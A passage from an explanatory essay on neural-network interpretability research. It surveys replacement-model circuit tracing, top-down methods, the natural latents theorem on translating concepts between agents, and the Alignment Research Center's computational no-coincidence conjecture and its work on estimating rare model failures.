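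Progress since Chinchilla partly weakens the argument from the record. Lindsey and colleagues report that, once they have built the replacement model, a trained researcher can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within two hours, though this applies only when the method works. But Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which reading transcripts of the models' behaviour worked as well as tools for reading activations in predicting how the models would behave in altered situations. This is a serious result if understanding the parts is supposed to help with prediction.

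Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty and then adjusting those patterns. Their approach also assumes that some patterns inside a network have human meanings, but they reject the attempt to build up an explanation from small parts.

Lindsey and colleagues consider top-down methods useful too, but point out that researchers have to guess what to look for. This can be hard. When Gurnee and colleagues studied line breaks, they first tried to locate the mechanism with probes alone and made little progress. They later realised they had been looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The features, despite their faults, showed them which quantities to study.

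### When two sets of concepts can be translated

Experiments can show that particular features have human meanings, but they do not explain why a network and a person should ever share a concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two agents' concepts can be translated. The agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but each explains these with their own hidden variables, called latents. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses.

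Both agents' latents must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Alice gets her guarantee exactly when her latent Λ also satisfies redundancy, which means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural".

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin, writes the result on two cards and adds an unrelated random number to each. The result of the toss is a natural latent. We can learn it from either card, and once we know it, reading one card doesn't help us predict the rest of the other. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate case. Any sizeable portion of the gas has nearly the same temperature, and once we know that temperature, the detailed states of distant portions are almost independent.

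These conditions are sufficient because they make Alice's latent part of what Bob's latent must contain. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so it is information that the two parts share. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so it contains everything they share, including Alice's latent. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once we know X₁. Alice's guarantee then requires X₁ to determine her latent. Bob could equally use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too.

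The theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and two batches of 1,000 flips. The majority result is almost always the same in both batches, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result on average.

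Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. In the earlier jointly normal example, height and weight are correlated, but we can't work out any non-trivial quantity exactly from height alone and also from weight alone. An exact natural latent exists only if the two variables share such a quantity and are independent once we know it. The theorem therefore supplies a condition that can fail, which the decomposition theorems lack.

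If Alice is a person and Bob is a network, the theorem gives some reason to expect translatable concepts. But while it guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, it doesn't limit how complicated the translation is. If Bob's latent is all of X₁, Alice's concept is present only in the sense that someone could calculate it from the raw data. The network need not have a direction or any other separate part for that concept. Unrestricted alignment maps have the same problem.

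Wentworth and Lorell suggest how to close the gap. A natural latent contains the least information that can account for the connection between X₁ and X₂, so a system that has to pass this information through a narrow channel should tend to represent the natural latent. This is plausible and would explain why training might produce shared concepts, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

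### Explanations that nobody has to read

Someone who wants assurance about a network may not need to understand its parts if a computer can check the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) develops this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, among the primes below a given number, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Below 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. As of 2025, mathematicians understood why this happens but could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

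To make the principle precise, the Alignment Research Center considers reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. A circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

For a circuit that behaves randomly, P would be an outrageous coincidence. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such cases, and the chance of none is about 1 in 2 to the power of 1.5 million. Yet some circuits have P for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit might flip the last bit and never change it again, so an input that ends in 0 always gives an output that ends in 1.

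The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a checking procedure V that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, runs in polynomial time and meets two requirements:

- If a circuit has the property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept it.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

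The advice serves as an explanation. It doesn't have to be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they are rare among random circuits. It also doesn't have to contain anything a person would recognise as a concept.

Jacob Hilton, who works at the centre, explains how to identify a coincidence without relying on mathematical taste. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, so they need no explanation. The same reasoning applies to circuits. If a gate takes about 30 bits to specify, a circuit with 10,000 gates takes about 300,000 bits, which allows up to 2 to the power of 300,000 circuits. That is far too few to expect even one to have the property by luck when n = 20.

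Hilton says the centre would probably have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property, but thinks this is very unlikely. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a plausible extra assumption would make the conjecture stronger. The conjecture remains unproven. It is also another existence claim, because its claim is that suitable advice exists, and it gives no method for finding it.

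The centre's later work is about estimating how often a network does something. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that some procedure, given enough advice about a model's structure, can estimate these frequencies at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Suppose a failure requires two conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the failure occurs on one input in a trillion, and random testing would need trillions of inputs to find many cases. If the advice includes the fact that the conditions are independent, a few million samples for each are enough to estimate both probabilities roughly, and multiplying them gives an estimate of the failure rate.

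In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director plans to spend six months trying to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect and correct misalignment, and calls this an ambitious bet. If it succeeds, people could use an explanation that only a computer can follow to learn that a model will almost never do something dangerous.
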